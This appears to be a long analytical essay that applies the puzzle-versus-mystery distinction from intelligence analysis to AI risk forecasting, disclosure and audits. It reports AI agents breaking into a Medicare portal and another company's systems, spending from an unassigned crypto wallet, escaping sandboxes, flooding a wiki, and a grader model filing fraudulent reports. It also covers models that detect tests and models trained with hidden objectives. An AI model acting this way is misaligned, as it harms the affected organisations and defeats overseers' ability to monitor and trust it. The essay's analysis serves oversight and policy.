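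In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues had people work out the cause of an explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* from several batches of evidence. Analysis of competing hypotheses reduced participants' bias towards their first explanation, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis. Treverton seems to have had results like this in mind when he wrote in Moore's book that the method "isn't all that valuable" for analysts beyond the novice level.

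Ten years later David Mandel, who had scored the Canadian forecasts, and two colleagues tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts. The analysts judged the probability that a person belonged to each of four tribes. Those who had just been trained in the method were better at telling which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who used no particular method. The researchers reduced the error by 61 percent with a much simpler procedure. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts.

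One likely reason for the weak results is that the grid, in its basic form, records whether a fact fits an explanation but not how strongly it favours that explanation over another. Unpaid wages are consistent with a coup, but also with the government struggling on for another year. The analyst in the earlier example learned more by asking how much more likely a sign was on one path than on the other. Both experiments also used puzzles, since the ship had already exploded and the person already belonged to a tribe, so they provide little evidence of how the method would work on a mystery.

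Scenario exercises have a better reputation than the evidence supports. Fishbein and Treverton cite the oil company Shell, which had used scenarios for some 30 years and, by most accounts, coped well with the oil shocks of the 1970s. But Shell is the example everyone gives, which suggests that there are not many others. Fishbein and Treverton also cite an estimate that a third of American companies use scenarios at least occasionally, and take this as a sign that executives find them helpful. This is weak evidence that scenarios work, because companies have paid for many things that did not.

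Experiments suggest that scenarios can both improve and distort judgment. Paul Schoemaker found that business students who had worked through scenarios gave wider ranges for quantities they were unsure of, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. But when Philip Tetlock asked experts to consider detailed scenarios for the future of Canada and Japan, they judged each scenario more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. An official who reads four vivid stories about the fragile state may likewise conclude that all four are quite probable. The analyst can guard against this by printing a probability beside each story and making sure that the four total no more than 100 percent.

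A good scenario may also have no effect. Early in 1941, senior American naval officers wrote a secret report on the possibility that an enemy would attack from aircraft carriers with aerial torpedoes. Officials read it with interest but had still not acted on it when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

There is even less evidence for sensemaking. Fishbein and Treverton take their model from aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, whose crews constantly look for small signs of trouble and have remarkably few accidents. But a carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and learns at once when something has gone wrong, while analysts of fragile states see a few collapses in a career. Fishbein and Treverton write that no one can say with confidence that their proposals would improve warning. Twenty years later, Spoor found only 48 publications that applied ideas about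 complexity to intelligence in any substantial way, and few of them showed how those ideas could improve the work.

### Can a framing be wrong?

The 2004 paper records a worry that busy officials might dismiss all this as "analytic self-defense". An analyst who has described four scenarios is safe whether the government falls or survives, because she can point to one that fits.

The incentives make this worse. Omand observed in 2005 that an analyst who predicts a revolution that never comes can always find plausible reasons why it didn't, while one who predicts calm before a revolution gets blamed for an intelligence failure. The analyst's safest course is to mention a possible revolution without saying how likely it is. But Omand also thought that his own committee had underestimated the pace of change in foreign regimes more often than it had overestimated it, so fear of blame cannot have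 been the only influence on its members.

The objection is fair to a bare list of scenarios, but less so to a list that includes signs to check by a set date. The analyst of the fragile state has committed to lowering her estimate to 10 percent if the officers' families are still at home in June. If they are, and she still says 20 percent in July, her colleagues can ask what else has changed. If she uses the same sign for a dozen countries, they can count how often a fall followed it and how often none did.

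This works only if the list is short and the signs are specific. Suppose that she lists twenty signs, each of which has a 10 percent chance of turning up in a quiet year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one appears is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

so she will nearly always have something to point to. "Rising tension" is worse still, since nobody can say when it has failed to rise.

Sensemaking is harder to check than a written estimate because the story changes every week and hindsight bias will distort what people remember of it. The group can guard against this by keeping a dated note of each Monday's story and of what would contradict it. Fishbein and Treverton wanted analysts to hold their discussions on web-logs, mainly to keep agencies talking to each other, but the logs would also preserve what everyone said.

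A warning is hardest to judge when it works. The donor reads the estimate and pays the soldiers, and the government survives. Nobody can then say whether 20 percent was right, because that figure allowed for the possibility that the donor would do nothing. But the analyst also said that the government would have only a 7 percent chance of falling if the soldiers got their pay. If they get it and the garrisons mutiny anyway, she may have been unlucky, but she more likely picked the wrong factor.

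## AI risk questions that have an answer today

AI risk covers harm people might do with AI systems, harm from systems that act against the wishes of those who build or use them, mistakes, and damage that companies and governments collectively cause without anyone intending it. Questions about these risks range from what may happen in the next decade to what is already in a company's server logs.

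Very few people have applied Treverton's distinction to AI, and most of them were addressing other questions. *Puzzles and Mysteries in Generative AI* (2025) uses it to compare how AI products help with mysteries, if they do. *AI's Not "The Answer" In Our World of Mysteries, Not Puzzles* (Mind Matters, 2025) argues that a focus on AI encourages people to see mysteries as puzzles.

*Something Mysterious Is Happening* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) comes closest to applying the distinction to AI risk. It borrows a method from intelligence warning and lists seven patterns of behaviour that might come before people lose control of an AI system, including deceiving people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The list serves the same purpose as the signs that the analyst of the fragile state wrote down in advance. The paper calls mysteries "known unknowns" and does not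 mention Treverton. If the test is whether an answer exists now, much of what the paper proposes monitoring is a puzzle, since a particular model either has deceived its testers or has not. Whether such behaviour will ever lead to a loss of control is a mystery.

The sorting below is therefore this reference's own application. It goes by where the answer lies, because that largely decides who could collect it.

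| Question | Where the answer lies | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Has an AI agent broken into this website? | The developer's logs, and perhaps the website's | The developer, the website's owner or an investigator |
| How much research does a company's AI do unaided? | The company's records | The company or an auditor |
| Do current models help novices with dangerous laboratory work? | No file anywhere | Researchers with a laboratory and volunteers |
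| Does this model have an objective that it conceals? | The model itself, if anywhere | Researchers who can open it up |

### Facts that companies hold

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then retrieved both public and non-public data by breaking into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

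OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed an address Services Australia keeps for public tip-offs. Nobody there dealt with the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

What the agent had done was a puzzle for all of those 92 days, but the obstacle to solving it changed twice. For up to 54 days, apparently nobody knew, though the answer was in OpenAI's logs and possibly in the portal's own. For the next 29 days OpenAI knew and Australia did not, which made the answer close to a secret in the older sense. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying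 anyone was at their discretion. For the last nine days the answer was in one of the government's own inboxes, much as the names of two September 11 hijackers had been in the CIA's files.

The long first delay was typical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's page for such cases. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, on June 26, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to finish a task. OpenAI found out in September.

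Nobody can read billions of runs by hand, so companies have to use AI models to search them, and those models have faults too. In the latest of the 19 incidents, on October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. An intelligence agency with a source like that would want a second source before it believed anything important from the first.

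The count of nineteen is also a poor guide to the total number of incidents. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Most of these may be trivial, but the companies decide which ones are, so outsiders cannot tell whether the published cases are the worst, the best understood or the least embarrassing.

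Outsiders sometimes solve one of these puzzles by themselves. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts came from OpenAI's agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how four of the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the day after the researchers' report that it had not disclosed the episode, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

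The researchers used open sources, which Nye thought intelligence agencies neglected in favor of stolen material. They were lucky to be studying a wiki, which keeps a public record of every change. The agent in the Medicare portal, by contrast, left no traces that an outsider could read.

The abilities of unreleased models are even less visible from outside. People learned that an internal version of Claude could trace the elliptic-curve seeds because Anthropic chose to tell them. Outsiders also depend on AI companies to disclose how far AI has taken over AI research, which matters because progress could speed up before they noticed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

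In November OpenAI followed this with a second post under the same main title. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved checking on a model's training but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

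These figures answer a narrower question than they seem to, because researchers choose what to give the agents. Suppose that agents complete 60 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, and that nine tasks in ten are easy. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

If researchers come to trust the agents and make half of the tasks hard, the rate becomes

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

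The published number can fall even if the agents are as good as before, because the company may rely on them for harder work. OpenAI's number rose, so its agents have probably improved by at least as much as the number suggests, unless researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. An auditor with the list of tasks could check whether they did. It is harder to say how much the agents speed up research, since that requires a comparison with what the same people would have done without them, which no log contains. In its September post, OpenAI said that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its individual measures did.

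### Answers that need an experiment

Biologists and security officials have worried for several years that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. There is an answer to whether the models available on a given date help much with the laboratory work, but nobody, including the developers, knows it until someone runs a trial.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the trial randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use AI models. Everyone then attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set, compared with five of the 76 without it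 (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial shows fairly conclusively that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists over a summer. Of the participants who had AI, 73 did not finish, and by the usual statistical standard, at most about 13 percent of similar people would have finished under the same conditions.

The trial is much less informative about whether AI helped at all, because so few people in either group finished that chance could hide a large effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but a rough 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The result is therefore consistent with AI nearly tripling a novice's chance of finishing or cutting it by more than three-quarters. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks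 together that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though their interval also includes no benefit.

The study therefore does not show that AI is safe in biology or that the worry was overblown. It did not test people with some training, who may be the more worrying group because they need less help. It also did not test the models that people use now. The results came out in February 2026, about half a year after the laboratory work, and developers have since released several generations of better models. A trial of those would be a new puzzle, and because it would need a laboratory and volunteers for months, its results would also be out of date when they were published.

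Other answers can be found only after a model is released. Sheahan (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, says in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory, because some failures arise only when many people use a model for things that no tester thought of. She uses a reasoning model to work out what went wrong from users' reactions. This is in effect collection from a very large number of witnesses, most of whom don't know that they have seen anything important. The method works only if users notice that something is off.

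### Answers inside the model

Developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, and then study what the resulting model does. If a model has learned to pursue a hidden objective, the evidence should be somewhere in the weights, and the problem is how to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a test in which researchers deliberately gave a language model a hidden objective. During training, developers often use a second program, a reward model, to score a language model's answers. The researchers trained the language model to seek high scores from reward models, even by exploiting their errors. They gave it documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit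 most of them. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited quirks that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective as well as specific habits.

Four teams who did not know the objective then looked for it, and three found it. They provoked the model into odd behaviour, searched its training data for clues, and used a technique that separates its internal activity into concepts people can recognise. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, so it had to question the model much as a customer would. One team is too few to prove that access made the difference, but it very likely helped.

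The result is encouraging because it shows that a puzzle of this sort can be solved, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The auditors had reason to expect to find something, and the training data included documents that practically described it. An objective that arose by accident would come with no such documents. A model might also have only a loose set of conflicting tendencies, as an undecided leader does, rather than a definite objective. A team told to find an objective might still report one.

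Success was also easy to recognise, since the people who had planted the objective could confirm it. With an ordinary model nobody can do that, and the common result will be a search that finds nothing. How reassuring that is depends on how good the search was, as it did with the inspectors in Iraq. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective and that an audit would find three out of four. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

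(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 0.03

If the audit would find only one in four, the chance falls only to

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.08

which is hardly any change. Planting objectives and counting how many the auditors find is one of the few ways to learn which of these calculations applies, although auditors may do better on planted objectives than on real ones.

### What a test can miss

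All these questions pass the test for a puzzle, but several of them are awkward ones.

A test of what a model can do gives only a lower bound on its abilities. An engineer who sees a missile fly 2,000 kilometres knows that its range is at least that, and a model that solves a problem has similarly shown that it can solve it. A model that fails may have lacked the right instructions, software or time, and the next tester may supply them. The lower bound is least informative when a model passes every test. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, measures them partly by the length of the tasks they complete, based on how long skilled people take. METR (2026) reported that the tasks behind its original measure had mostly taken people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones as models improved. Longer tasks are expensive to time, since timing two people on each of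 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of expert work. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Test results also go out of date. A finding about one version of a model is weak evidence about the next, and a company can make the same model more capable by giving it better tools. Like bin Laden's address, the answer is definite on any given date but much less useful a few months later, so a careful official would check the date of a test before its score.

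Another difficulty is that models may detect when someone is testing them. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 more often stated that it might be in a test than other recent Claude models did, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

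This resembles Treverton's adversary who adapts to our defences, and India's concealment of its nuclear tests. But India meant to deceive, whereas a model may never have planned to mislead anyone. It may have learned in training to behave carefully in certain situations, and the adaptation may come from its developers, who keep training models until they do well on the available tests. The effect on the evidence is much the same, so it would be a mistake to wait for proof of intent before worrying about it.

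As in India's case, the question is still a puzzle, because how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested is a fact about that model. Investigators can also run experiments that spies cannot. A government can try an ultimatum on a leader only once, but a tester can give the same situation to a thousand fresh copies of a model, then change one detail and repeat the test.

Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, which is what it writes while working through a problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it also caught the model cheating in many cases. This source of evidence may not last. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of a newer model, Astra,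 revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. During the Cold War, the United States could read the telemetry of Soviet missiles only while the Soviets sent it in a readable form, and AI testers similarly have no guarantee that chains of thought will remain informative.

### Disclosure and audits as collection

Governments do not need to steal most of these answers, because they can require companies to disclose them. As with spying, however, they will get only the information they ask for.

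So far, companies have volunteered most of what outsiders know. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under the disclosure framework that OpenAI set up after the wiki incident. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States would not have covered such events. Europe has a code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into either category. The people who wrote the code made reasonable guesses about which kinds of incident would matter, but did not anticipate this one.

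The Australian government has accepted a recommendation that companies must report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027.

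A duty to report would have helped in the Medicare breach, but it would not have removed the whole delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell Australia within three days of learning about the breach, it would have sent the email around August 15 instead of September 10, 26 days sooner. The duty would not have shortened the 54 days before anyone at OpenAI had recorded the breach. A deadline that starts when a company finds out also gives it a reason not to look very hard. A better rule would also require companies to keep their agents' logs, search them regularly, and have someone independent check that they do. The nine-day delay inside the Australian government is for the government to fix.

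Wider rules bring in more reports, and somebody has to read them. A regulator that received tens of thousands of episodes would have more to read than the agency with 5,000 leads, and probably fewer staff. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes a partial remedy for the United States, a weekly council where the leading AI companies and senior intelligence officials would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities. Including near misses may be the best part of this idea, since inquiries after a disaster usually leave them out. But the companies would choose much of what to bring, which is a common weakness of such meetings.

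Auditors are supposed to get around that. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

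An auditor with access to a company's logs could establish how many incidents it had recorded by a certain date, when its staff learned of each, and whether its published list omits anything serious. She could also ask which tasks a claim about automated research is based on. METR did something similar on a small scale with GPT-5 when it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its own test results were not misleading. Checklist answers are the company's own statements, which an auditor with access to records could compare with what happened.

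A company may have excellent controls, such as procedures for reviewing its agents' logs, while one of its models has a tendency that no one has noticed. Finding that tendency would take the kind of access that the three successful teams had in the hidden-objective experiment. Access alone is not enough, since Enron's auditors had plenty of it, but Enron was paying them. The six AI companies will also hire their own auditors, and until the standards arrive, what those auditors may examine will depend largely on their contracts with the companies.

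## AI risk questions that depend on choices not yet made

People in the field argue that AI risk is mostly a mystery, though they tend to make the argument in pieces. Even an auditor who could read every AI company's records could not tell a government whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050, because the gravest outcomes depend on how developers, states, users and future AI systems respond to one another, and none of them has settled those responses yet. The past is little help because nothing comparable has happened before. If all of this is right, the question is also a complexity in Treverton's sense.

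### Testing the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks developers can make the risks very small with the right choices.

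Amodei has a stake in this view because it is his reason for running an AI company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts it more than he argues for it. It is hard to deny that choices matter. The more serious problem is that the difficulty of alignment, which means making a very capable AI system reliably do what its developers intend, may matter as much. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that would take many years. They disagree partly about how hard the technical problem is, which no company's decision next month will change. Its difficulty is an unknown fact, like the amount of oil in a field, but the only way to measure it may be to do the research.

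A table with invented numbers shows why this matters. Each entry is the chance of a catastrophe.

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Developers take their time | 1% | 20% |
| Developers hurry | 5% | 60% |

If the two columns are equally likely, and so are the two rows, the overall chance is 21.5 percent. Learning only what the developers would choose would change that estimate to 10.5 or 32.5 percent, while learning only how hard alignment is would change it to 3 or 40 percent. Choices matter a great deal here, as Amodei says, but the difficulty of alignment matters more. The first premise can therefore be true even if AI risk is largely a very hard puzzle.

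The second premise, that the responses are still open, is true of most future choices but not all. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race whatever happens. Whether the leadership is already determined to race is a puzzle, like whether a leader has decided to attack, and it may well not have decided yet. In that case, a spy in Beijing could not discover its decision, because there would be none to discover. The United States would have to test the response by offering to negotiate, and the leadership might decide only because it had received the offer.

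The third premise is the weakest, because people on both sides do reason from the past. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a group of sceptical forecasters who started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and a group of worried experts who started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both precedents are real, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. Many of the smaller questions within the larger one also have precedents. For example, AI companies have delayed training runs before, and anyone can look up what their rivals did next.

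### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security around its model weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He says no incident prompted it.

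The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of the six-week delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In his group's model, it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The figure is so small at least partly because Anthropic did not stop its research, so the run can use whatever the company learns before it starts.

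Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five, on the generous assumption that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence, and got 37 days for the 14-day wait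 and 126 for a 60-day one. All these delays are far shorter than Amodei's year or two because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Anyone who estimates the effect of such a delay has to fill in several inputs, and they are of different kinds.

| Input | Kind | Where the answer is, or what will decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic have a run ready in November? | Puzzle | Anthropic's records |
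| How far ahead of its rivals is it? | Puzzle | Several companies' records, which no single company can see |
| How much do today's models speed up research? | Puzzle | Records and experiments |
| How hard will the next advances be to find? | Probably a puzzle, but nobody can solve it yet | The research itself |
| Will OpenAI slow down too? | Mystery | OpenAI's decisions over the coming months |
| Will China's companies slow down, catch up or combine? | Mystery | Their decisions and their government's |
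| Will Congress make waiting periods compulsory? | Mystery | Votes by members who were not yet in their seats |

The first row is harder to settle than it looks. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That may be right, but an outsider has only the company's word that the pause is real.

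The choices in the rows about rivals can change the answer severalfold. Suppose that Anthropic would be first to some dangerous capability, that OpenAI would get there 20 days later, and that Anthropic's precautions would delay it by 42 days. If OpenAI carries on as before, the world gets the capability 20 days late. If OpenAI adopts the same precautions, the delay is 42 days. If OpenAI sees a chance to take the lead and cuts ten days from its own schedule, the delay is 10 days. Better information could improve the estimate of the 20-day gap, but which of the three results applies depends on how OpenAI reacts.

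OpenAI's recent actions give some evidence of how it might react. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published one proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI should become. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes an earlier pause at OpenAI in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment for testing it. Lotz mentions another in September, after a model got around security controls to reach the internet. These pauses show that OpenAI will slow down after its own accidents, but they are poor evidence that it would do so because a competitor had.

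Amodei expects good behaviour to spread. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and a practice that helps with hiring is probably easier to copy than a six-week delay. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 AI company employees, is less optimistic. It asks for American support for an international effort and describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

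The dispute about China also involves both facts and guesses. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States has a large enough lead to slow down, because it has about nine times China's AI computing power. He estimates that a leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

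In that example, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. Parrack raises the objection that China might pool its computing power when American companies could not. If the pool were three times as large as one Chinese lab's share, the American lab's advantage in computing power would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2, and its research would be only about 1.08 times as fast as China's. Analysts can count the chips in each country, but how much protection those numbers give the United States depends partly on whether Beijing decides to pool China's computing power.

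### Would new facts settle the dispute?

If AI risk were mainly a puzzle, people who disagree about it should be able to name findings that would narrow their disagreement. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people to try. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

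The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. Each group understood the other's arguments well enough to summarise them, but the forecasts shifted mostly for other reasons. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This supports the first premise, because these three were responding to a change in other people's behaviour.

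The participants then looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

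This looks like strong evidence that facts would not settle the dispute, but part of it is arithmetic. Suppose that a worried forecaster says 20 percent and a sceptic says 1 percent, and that both think a certain dangerous finding is 25 percent likely. If it comes, they will move to 26 and 3.1 percent. If it does not, they will move to 18 and 0.3. The gap is now 19 points, and the average gap afterwards will be

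0.25 × 22.9 + 0.75 × 17.7 = 19.0

which is no change at all. This is not an accident of the numbers. A consistent forecaster never expects evidence to move her in a particular direction on average, so two people who agree on how likely a finding is cannot expect it to bring them closer. They can expect that only if they disagree about how likely the finding is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes a similar point in words: if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The 5 percent figure is a forecast of how much one answer would help, and several surprising answers in a row could still do far more.

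A better reason for doubt is that the two groups wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI system seeking power. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is closer to a real demonstration than anything the sceptics had in 2023, so asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

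The two groups also disagreed much less about whether AI would go badly than about when. Both thought AI had about a 90 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100. The median sceptic saw a 30 percent chance of at least one severe outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40 percent chance. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Facts about the speed of progress therefore matter more to the dispute than one would conclude from the 5 percent.

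### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of those facts are now available. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders, the public and himself against 18 months of progress. Some of the forecasts come from LEAP, an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute set up after the 2023 study, and one comes from a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers.

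| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, higher than most: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
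| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public did worst. Researchers did better, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

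The five mistakes in the table may come largely from one. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or fall back to the older trend. He often forecast something between the two, and progress stayed on the faster trend. Forecasters who shared that uncertainty were wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, just as an agency with one wrong belief can get a dozen forecasts wrong. These results are therefore weaker evidence about anyone's general skill than five independent mistakes would be.

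These results are still awkward for the sceptics of 2023, most of whom were superforecasters. Assuming that the world changes slowly works well in most forecasting tournaments, but it failed on this subject. Someone who expected AI to become the dominant force around 2450 should probably switch to a much earlier date. It is less clear that she should also raise her estimate of extinction by 2100 to anything like 20 percent, because a model that solves mathematics problems ahead of schedule might also help with alignment. The institute asks how far people should trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever group proves right about 2030, and it leaves the question open.

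### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

If people forecast AI's abilities this badly over 18 months, their forecasts of extinction over 75 years may be worthless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had made a similar argument in July 2024, in an essay on why probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways to estimate such a probability. Insurers count past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no other set of events is clearly similar enough. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physical theory, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves forecasters' own judgement, and researchers cannot check who is good at judging events this rare. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

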